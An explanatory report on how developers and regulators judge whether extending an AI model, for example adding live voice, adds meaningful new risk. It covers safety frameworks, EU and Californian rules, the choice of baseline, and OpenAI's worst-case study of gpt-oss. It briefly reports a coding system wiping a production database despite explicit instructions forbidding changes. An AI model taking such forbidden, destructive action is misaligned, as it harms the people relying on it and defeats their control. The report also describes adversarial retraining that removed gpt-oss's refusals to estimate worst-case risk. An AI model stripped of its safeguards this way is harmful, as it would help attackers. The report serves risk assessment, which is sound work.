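# How to judge whether extending an existing AI capability adds meaningful new risk

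## What is judged, and the terms used

A company wants to add speech to an AI model that reads and writes text. It has to decide whether letting the model hold telephone conversations would make the world more dangerous, even though speech adds no new knowledge to the model.

Developers often face this decision because they keep extending models they have already released, for example with image input, faster replies, more languages or a longer memory of the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on abilities the model already had (OpenAI, 2026). Some of these decisions are made informally by people who know the system, without stated scenarios, thresholds or a recorded comparison. Others follow a structured procedure like those the largest developers have published. In both cases, the people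 deciding need to estimate how much more harm is likely with the addition than without it.

### Terms for the change

An extension is a change that gives an existing model a new way to take in information, produce output or act, without necessarily making it more knowledgeable. Adding a voice to a text model is an extension, but a larger model that has learned more chemistry is a new model.

Many extensions add a modality, which is a kind of input or output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, counts text, images, video and robotic actions as modalities. Other extensions keep the same modalities. One example is a longer context window, which increases the amount of input a model can take into account at once and lets a chatbot discuss a whole novel where it used to lose the early chapters. Another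 is real-time operation, which means replying fast enough for a live conversation. A system that needs ten seconds for each sentence may produce good speech and still be useless on the telephone.

An affordance is something that a product's set-up lets a model do, such as use a web browser or run as a thousand copies, as distinct from what the model knows. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions an incident in which a coding system wiped an entire production database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Whatever went wrong inside the model, the system could wipe the database only because its set-up gave it write access.

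### Terms for the comparison

Marginal risk is the risk that exists with the extension minus the risk that would exist without it. Phone scams existed before synthetic voices, so the marginal risk of adding a new voice does not include fraud that would have happened anyway. Bengio and colleagues define the term similarly for whole models, as the increase in risk "beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies".

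The baseline is what the extended capability is compared with. It can be older tools, the developer's earlier model, or the best model that anyone can already use. A talking model looks more dangerous when compared with a text-only model than with a rival's talking model that has been on sale for a year.

The subtraction that defines marginal risk is simple to state but hard to carry out. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) proposed an early framework for assessing marginal risk in openly released models. They found that existing research could not establish it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They attributed part of the disagreement in the field to studies examining different parts of the question under different assumptions.

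Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline. If 20 beginners in 100 complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 30 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. One of the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based on uplift. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model can also add risk without giving uplift on individual tasks. For example, a model that talks to victims no better than a human accomplice gives a fraudster no uplift on any single call, but it adds risk if the fraudster can now use it to make a thousand calls at once.

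A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause which harm, how, and what now stops them. Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and national security work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses it to work out which abilities would significantly raise the risk of severe harm and which defences would reduce that risk most. In a threat model for the new voice, a thief might find a recording of a young man in a public video, have the model imitate him, ring his grandmother and plead for bail. The obstacle today may be the lack of a convincing imitation, the hours that such calls take, or a bank that holds large transfers for a day. The voice removes some of these obstacles but does not affect the bank's delay.

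A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harmful use. OpenAI groups its defences against malicious users by the claim each must support: the model refuses harmful requests and withstands attempts to trick it, monitoring stops abusers before the harm grows too large, or the people with access will not use the model for severe harm. Allowing only a few preset voices would be a safeguard against the call to the grandmother.

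### Four ways an extension can add risk

Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is, and a rough sum makes that concrete. For each kind of harm *k*, let *n* be the number of attempts in a year, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *L* the average loss when one does. Then

*R* = Σ *n*ₖ × *p*ₖ × *L*ₖ

and the marginal risk of an extension is *R* with it minus *R* without it. Nobody knows these numbers well. The sum is still useful for seeing where an extension can push the total up without any gain in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

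Extending a capability can give access to a new kind of harm. A text model can write the script for a scam call to a grandmother, but it cannot imitate her grandson's voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorised voice generation and speaker identification among the risks OpenAI evaluated before giving the model a voice. Neither risk has a counterpart in a text-only system, so adding a voice adds both to the total risk.

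An existing harm can also become cheaper to carry out or larger in scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human scammer makes 50 calls a day, deceives one person in 100 and takes $1,000 from each victim. The expected loss is $500 a day. Software that makes 5,000 calls a day, deceives one person in 500 and takes the same amount from each victim causes an expected loss of $10,000 a day. The loss is twenty times larger because the number of calls, *n*, is 100 times higher, while the chance that a call succeeds, *p*, is only five times lower.

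Extending a capability may make it useful to new attackers or expose new victims. A thief who writes only Hausa gets little from a model that works only in English. Someone who cannot read is safe from a fraudulent letter but not from a fraudulent phone call. The victims may also be the product's own users, since someone who would never type to a chatbot for three hours might talk to one for that long. Both *n* and the list of harms can therefore grow even if the quality of the model's answers doesn't change.

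Safeguards built for the old form may fail in the new one. A filter that scans typed words will miss the same words in a photograph or a recording unless the developer first turns them into text. A model that learned to refuse in short exchanges may not refuse in very long ones. In such cases the model could already give the harmful answer, and the safeguard kept *p* low.

None of the four mechanisms requires the model to improve at the abilities that developers measure under their safety rules, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. A model can get the same score on tests of those abilities before and after the extension while each mechanism is at work. The word "capability" can also be used more broadly. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and under that definition a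 model that gains speech has gained a capability.

### Frontier safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and for the safeguards they need. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that counts both companies as members. By December 2025 twelve companies had one. Nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The companies write these frameworks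 themselves, though a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, now obliges large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. A system card is a developer's published report on a particular model. The one for GPT-4o covers the model's capabilities and limitations, the safety tests, the measures OpenAI took in response, and some outside assessments. Developers write the system cards too, so the company that judges an extension is usually the one that wants to release it.

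### Catastrophic harm and everyday harm

The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a parallel, sets the catastrophic level at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. The Forum argues that harms that are vast, sudden and possibly irreversible deserve a separate layer of scrutiny because ordinary risk management may be inadequate for them. OpenAI handles lesser harms through the rest of its safety work.

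Taken one case at a time, fraud, sexual abuse imagery and emotional harm fall far below that bar. They are everyday harms in the sense that they already happen to individuals, and often. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual imagery is well documented, although systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain scarce. Catastrophes have few historical precedents, so developers rely on threat models, expert opinion and tests of what a model can do.

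An extension can add negligible risk of catastrophe but serious risk of everyday harm, because different obstacles stand in the way of each. A would-be poisoner lacks materials, laboratory skill and specialist knowledge, and hearing instructions instead of reading them supplies very little of that. But a cheap, convincing voice gives a fraudster what he lacks, which is a victim's trust and the hours to win it. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks" is compatible with the list of new audio risks in the same document, because the conclusion covers only the categories in the company's framework and not telephone fraud.

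The way frameworks count harm widens the gap. If ten million people lose $1,000 each, the total is $10 billion, still well short of OpenAI's threshold. Before OpenAI tracks a category of risk most closely, it also requires that the harm be "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome counts as net new if existing tools could not have produced it at the same scale, or for the same cost, or in the hands of the same kind of attacker, so a crime that has only become cheaper can meet that condition. Most fraud is excluded because the harm is too small and, often, because it can be remedied.

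Where to draw the line is partly a choice, and companies have chosen differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and studies emotional well-being elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes child sexual exploitation, according to the METR comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also brings manipulation back, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026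 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the thresholds may change again.

An extension that was harmless on the catastrophic scale two years ago may not be harmless there now. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If a voice or image channel bypassed such a model's filters, the help it released would fall short of catastrophic. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that level is reserved for systems that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. With such a model, much of the protection against severe harm lies in the safeguards, so an extension that weakens them can matter on both scales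 even if it gives the model no new abilities.

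## Deciding whether an extension needs a new assessment

Most changes to a released model never get their own safety assessment, because developers change their products too often and careful testing is slow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned this when the first version of its safety framework required an evaluation every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the schedule led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on the policy's web page that it had finished one round three days late because staff wanted more time to draw out what the models could do. It then lengthened the interval to six months.

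Every framework therefore needs a trigger, a rule for which changes prompt an assessment. A mistake at this stage is harder to correct than a mistake in the testing itself, because if a company never tests a new voice, for example, there are no results for anyone to review.

### Triggers based on computing power

The early frameworks relied on growth in a model's effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the gains from better training methods. A model trained with twice the computing power, by methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. The version of Anthropic's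 policy adopted in October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, which is the further training a model gets after its main run. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

A new modality could pass under all of these rules because it costs so little to add. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trained a text model with 10²⁶ operations and then taught it speech with another 5 × 10²⁴, using the same methods. The ratio of new to old effective compute is

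(10²⁶ + 5 × 10²⁴) / 10²⁶ = 1.05

The company could add sixty extensions of that size before it reached Anthropic's factor of four.

A large jump in effective compute is a reasonable warning that a model's dangerous abilities may have improved, because models trained with more of it tend to get better at most things along a fairly smooth trend. It is a poor guide to the risk from adding speech, which can make a model riskier without improving its test scores.

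The time limits meant that such extensions were eventually assessed. But if the company released the voice one month after a full assessment, people could use it for five months before the next one was due. Anthropic's older policy also let its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, order an assessment at any time. A worried employee could therefore take concerns to the officer, but adding speech did not itself trigger an assessment.

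### OpenAI's two sets of rules

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a launch or an update if the model could plausibly cross a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks that come with it. The framework sets no fixed multiple as a trigger. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with the safeguards against it and estimates the remaining risk. A separate Capabilities Report holds the test results. One example of a covered deployment is a significant change in the conditions under which an existing model runs, such as "significant new features", if the change makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable".

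An extension can require a new assessment without making the model more capable, because undermining either the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report is enough. Suppose a model has reached OpenAI's "High" level in biology, and its Safeguards Report relies on a filter for typed words. Adding speech leaves the Capabilities Report accurate, but the filter would miss spoken requests, so OpenAI would have to reassess the model. If OpenAI added the same speech to a model far below every threshold, there would be no Safeguards Report to undermine and little chance of reaching a threshold. The framework would not apply, no matter how useful the voice was to scammers.

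Under a footnote, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already placed below "High", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a small model to imitate a large one, and quantising means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Neither is likely to add abilities. Fine-tuning can, however. A company can use it to teach a model to speak, for example, and the footnote would cover the resulting model. The exemption is becoming narrower in practice, because it doesn't apply to models derived from one that has already reached "High", as GPT-6 Astra has in cybersecurity.

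OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. But the group can only settle doubts that someone raises, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which has a context window of about a million tokens, without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. If the framework applies, the model goes through automated tests, and the group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. Safeguards can carry over from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

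OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that, for models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The integration example matters for extensions because a company can build a telephone agent around an existing model without training it further.

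For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under European rules. Between these reviews, it may run quick tests, which it calls light-touch evaluations, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. It may do this, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had skipped one. Their value for a new voice would also depend on testing the voice itself, because rerunning the old typed questions would mostly confirm that the model's knowledge had not changed.

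### How Anthropic, Google and Meta decide

Anthropic now decides when to assess risk mainly by schedule. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Adding a voice to an existing Claude model would almost certainly not meet that test. The voice would wait for the next Risk Report, possibly for months, and might get little space in it. Judging by its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives about one page out of sixty in its chapter on misaligned models to models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2".

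Under Anthropic's policy, an extension can also matter because of its effect on safeguards. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep its practice in line with that description or track and report noteworthy departures. If adding speech made a described filter less effective, Anthropic would have something to report even if the model was no more capable. The policy covers only the gravest harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so it would not apply to telephone fraud in either case.

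Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a text model and a successor that adds speech would normally be one model.

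To apply the test, Google looks at a version's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google should therefore notice when a model gains speech, which plausibly counts as a meaningful new capability. The second part of the test is harder to satisfy, because it depends on why Google accepted the text model. Adding speech hardly weakens Google's reasoning if the text model was accepted as too weak to do severe harm, but may weaken it a great deal if Google relied on safeguards.

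Google typically carries out the check when a round of post-training ends, so extending a model without further training doesn't prompt it. For example, a developer can make a text model talk by adding one program that turns speech into text for the model and another that turns the model's text into speech.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2) is the only one of these frameworks that names speech as a possible trigger for a new report. Meta publishes a new report when it releases an existing model with significant changes that materially increase its capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Examples of such changes include new tools and "new input or output modalities (e.g., vision, audio, speech, robotics control)". A new modality triggers a report only if it materially increases a capability in one of those areas.

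A voice capability fits more easily under Meta's list of catastrophes, which includes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams", with impersonation among the methods. A scam call to a grandmother, repeated a million times, falls within the framework. But Meta's example abilities for this scenario are running thousands of fake accounts and laundering the proceeds. They don't include speaking convincingly, so an assessor would have to notice the connection unprompted.

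Meta keeps a model's existing risk level when a change is not material, under safeguards at least equivalent to the old ones. It updates a report promptly when circumstances materially alter the earlier assessment, for instance after a major incident or when it deploys a model with more affordances. Before it gives a feature to a limited percentage of users, it makes a preliminary assessment if the trial version is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier versions in the areas of catastrophic risk. This last rule is useful because companies often introduce features this way, and an assessment required only at general release would come after many people had already used the feature.

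All four companies rely on words such as "significant", "material" and "meaningful", and each company interprets its own words. They have some reason to rely on judgment, because no number has yet been shown to track the risk of an extension. But deciding not to assess an extension is itself a small risk assessment, which companies usually make quickly and without a public record.

### What the European Code requires

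European rules constrain that discretion more tightly. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify accepting the model's risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

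Measure 7.6 of the chapter governs updates. A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company itself named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. (A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do.)
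- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because better ways of testing have appeared.

Live voice fits the measure's examples about affordances and use. Neither example requires new knowledge or further training, so the measure also covers a voice feature assembled from separate programs. The measure's first example lets a careful company bind itself in advance. If its report for the text model stated that the justification assumed typed input, adding speech would be enough to trigger the measure.

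The Code's rule on timing is stricter than anything in the companies' own frameworks. Before a company puts a deliberate change on the market, it must complete both the updated report and the full assessment behind it. It has a reasonable time to complete the update only when the cause is outside its control, such as an incident. An extension is nearly always deliberate. Anthropic's calendar allows it to release a voice and analyze it months later, but as a signatory it could not do this in Europe if the voice materially undermined its earlier justification.

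Measure 7.6 also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. OpenAI's three exceptions come from this passage, but their wording is narrower. The Code excuses a company if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same, whereas OpenAI mentions only material changes in capabilities. Adding speech to an old model could therefore qualify for an exception under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's.

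All of this applies to the company that provides the model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a start-up that adds speech to someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the changed model only if its modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The speech training in the earlier example used a twentieth, so a start-up that did the same would generally not become the provider.

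### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets companies save work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model", one whose risks are already acceptable. If the new model is similarly safe or safer for a given risk, the company doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. If this is true for every risk the company has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update. Developers often make a less formal version of this comparison when they argue that an extension is the model people already have, with a new way of talking to it.

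Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions, and the model must meet all of them for the risk in question. First, the company cannot reasonably foresee any materially different way the new model could lead to the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

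In an invented case, a company released a text model in early 2026 after completing the full assessment and sending its report to the AI Office. A filter checks what users type and blocks requests for help with weapons. In the autumn, the company wants to add live voice. The new version processes speech directly, replies within half a second and can imitate a voice from a short recording. The company proposes the text version as the safe reference model.

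The benchmark results raise no concern, because the voice version answers typed questions about pathogens and computer intrusion as well as the text model did, or slightly worse. A test of spoken persuasion might be more informative, but it can't be run on the text model, so there would be no earlier score to compare with.

Whether the scenarios change depends on the risk. For biological weapons, the company can reasonably say that nothing has changed, because the same people face the same obstacles in the laboratory. But for harmful manipulation, which the Code also covers, adding the voice creates a materially different scenario that is easy to foresee. The threat model for the text version would involve fake accounts that post and send messages. With the voice, someone could telephone 50,000 voters the night before an election and sound like a local official.

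The condition on differences fails for both risks. For manipulation, the ability to hold thousands of live calls is a known new affordance that could foreseeably increase the risk. For biological weapons, the filter cannot read sound, so the model's trained refusals would be the only safeguard against a spoken request for help with a pathogen. If the text model's risk was acceptable partly because of the filter, the talking model is not similarly safe. The company could run the filter on a transcript of the speech, and if the transcription were reliable, the comparison might succeed for biological weapons. This change would not address the manipulation risk from calls to voters.

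So the voice meets the condition that the company can check with a test, but not the one that depends on thinking about the product. The company can still release the voice, but it can't rely on the comparison to justify doing so. Because the earlier justification never considered telephone calls, the company has to finish a new assessment of manipulation before the voice goes on sale.

The company could look for a better reference among older models. A safe reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full process, but the Code also allows models that were on the market before its publication on 10 July 2025. Several of those, including GPT-4o, could already talk. If the company had such a model of its own, the scenarios would match much more closely. The benchmarks would then be the obstacle, since a model from 2026 would very probably outscore one from 2024 or early 2025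 on biology and computer intrusion. The company cannot use one reference for voice and another for test scores, because a single model has to satisfy all three conditions for a given risk.

The allowance for older models also requires the company to know enough about the older model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, but a rival's product would seldom qualify. There must also be no other reasonable ground to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable, so a record of serious misuse could disqualify it. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the company must leave a wide enough safety margin.

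Even so, the allowance is generous. The older models qualify because they were already in use and no one has given a good reason to think them dangerous, though the Code did not require anyone to show that they were safe. That reasoning is defensible for catastrophic harm, which would have been noticed, but weaker for manipulation, where a campaign could succeed without anyone tracing it to a model. The allowance helps most with small changes to old models, and it will matter less each year as those models go out of use.

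### California's "substantially modified" models

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in that report.

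California's law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under that law, does not separately define the term. The closest passages cover the European rule on updates and the optional light-touch evaluations.

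A transparency report must list the languages a model supports and the modalities of its output, so adding speech output or support for Hausa to a text model makes its published report incomplete. This is an argument for treating such changes as substantial, since the legislature thought these facts important enough to publish. It isn't conclusive, because the report must also include details as minor as the developer's web address. The argument also doesn't apply to image input or a longer context window, which change neither the languages nor the form of the output.

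## Choosing what to compare the extension with

When a company does assess an extension, its choice of baseline can decide the answer before any testing starts.

### One voice feature against four baselines

Suppose a company's model already talks in four preset voices, and the company wants to let it copy anyone's voice from a ten-second recording. To find out how convincing the copies are, the company has the model telephone 100 volunteers in the voice of a relative. Sixty believe they are talking to the relative. The company then repeats the test with four other tools. The figures are invented.

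| Baseline | Volunteers deceived with the baseline | Volunteers deceived with the new feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| The company's previous model | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| The best product anyone can use | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| The best downloadable model | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The difference is largest in comparison with the previous model, which had only preset voices. This comparison overstates what fraudsters gain, because they can already use other companies' tools. But the previous model is often the best baseline for harm to the product's own users. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot that sounds like a dead parent was probably already using the chatbot, and would be unlikely to have set up a downloaded model to get the same effect.

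The comparison with the best product suggests that the feature adds almost no risk. Before relying on that result, the company should check whether fraudsters can use the rival's product. If it copies a voice only after the voice's owner has read a consent statement aloud, a fraudster can't use it with a clip from a public video. The best tool left to the fraudster is then the downloadable model, and comparing the feature with that model raises the difference from 2 points to 20.

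A downloadable model has no consent check that its user can't remove, but running it takes a suitable computer and some skill. If one fraudster in ten can manage it and the rest fall back on the tools of 2021, the average baseline is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5

and the new feature adds 42.5 points. That figure would drop as soon as somebody put the downloadable model behind a simple website.

To judge the risk of fraud, the company should therefore compare the extension with the tools attackers can get now, counting a rival's safeguards as part of the rival's product. The comparison with 2021 mostly measures what other people's AI has added since then, which the company can't undo by withholding one feature. The advantage of the 2021 baseline is that it stays fixed while products improve.

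For that reason, developers often write fixed dates into their thresholds. OpenAI has a baseline for AI research, based on what its own researchers could do in 2024, in addition to its 2021 baseline for biological weapons. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can replace the few hundred specialists who could design a new biological or chemical weapon. The baseline for that threshold is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

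### When OpenAI counts a harm as "net new"

OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which kinds of harm its framework should cover most closely. It tracks an area of capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
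- **Severe:** A plausible threat model in the area ends in harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe.
- **Net new:** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and the kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm as soon as it happens, or cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists.

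The baseline for "net new" harm excludes frontier AI, so a competitor's talking model doesn't stop a harm from counting as new, no matter how many people use it. Voice-cloning fraud could therefore count as net new, but the severity criterion excludes it.

That criterion is contested. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, it added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. Mowshowitz noted that the "Critical" level in the framework's first version described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that persuasive could plausibly cause harm well beyond ordinary fraud, and a familiar voice might make it even more persuasive.

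### A six-step procedure

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed their marginal-risk framework for models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps. Applied to the voice feature, they would be:

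1. Specify the threat model, which here is the scam call to a grandmother in her grandson's voice.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists. The company estimates how many such calls fraudsters make now, with which tools, and how much they take.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist, such as banks that delay large transfers and families that agree on a password.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. The telephone test would belong here.
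5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Ringing the grandson back on his own number works however good the copy is, whereas a bank that recognises customers by their voices would need a new system.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The volunteers may have been more suspicious than a frightened grandmother, for example.

Under the procedure, the baseline includes more than a rival's test score. If banks stop most of the payments, a voice that deceives 60 people in the test instead of 40 may cause far fewer than 20 extra losses. But if the new voice also gets past the banks' checks, losses may rise by more than 20.

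*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI made a detailed comparison with existing technology before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about such a model after release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

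OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of openly available models. The first test uses a fixed threshold, but the second depends on which other models are openly available, so its result can change when another developer releases one.

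Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

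OpenAI compared the results with three downloadable models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It also used a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 to estimate how much browsing would help that model. For the closed baseline, it used its own o3. In biology it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, assuming that attackers might trick the public version or split a harmful question into harmless parts. In cybersecurity it used the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

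Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests favours release. It assumes that attackers already have access to all of o3's knowledge, which makes gpt-oss appear to add less. In the voice example, this would be like assuming that every fraudster could get past the rival's consent check. But o3 was also a useful reference point for the first question. OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High", so a weaker model should be below "High" too.

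In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing. Its lead over the downloadable models varied:

- On unwritten laboratory knowledge, it was level with Kimi K2.
- On finding errors in published laboratory procedures, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, though still below human experts.
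- On long answers about making biological weapons, it was within the margin of error of all three.
- On troubleshooting procedures that experts had written down from their own laboratory work, it was clearly ahead of its competitors, even before the retraining.

Without browsing, the version that OpenAI planned to release had an openly available equal or near-equal on most of the biology tests.

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

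OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the models might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI released them.

The evidence supports that judgment better than gpt-oss's small leads over other open models might suggest, because only gpt-oss received the malicious retraining. The true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Some results also had margins of error several points wide.

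Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though they acknowledged that ease of retraining or use could also matter. Leaving these out would be a serious omission for a voice feature, because a fraudster may prefer a one-click tool that produces a slightly worse imitation to a better tool that takes a weekend to install.

The baseline was already changing during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the comparison on SecureBio's tests doesn't include them. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues considered existing frontier models well below "High" in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached "Critical". A company that promises its model will be no more dangerous than the best existing one is therefore promising much less than it would have been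 in 2025.

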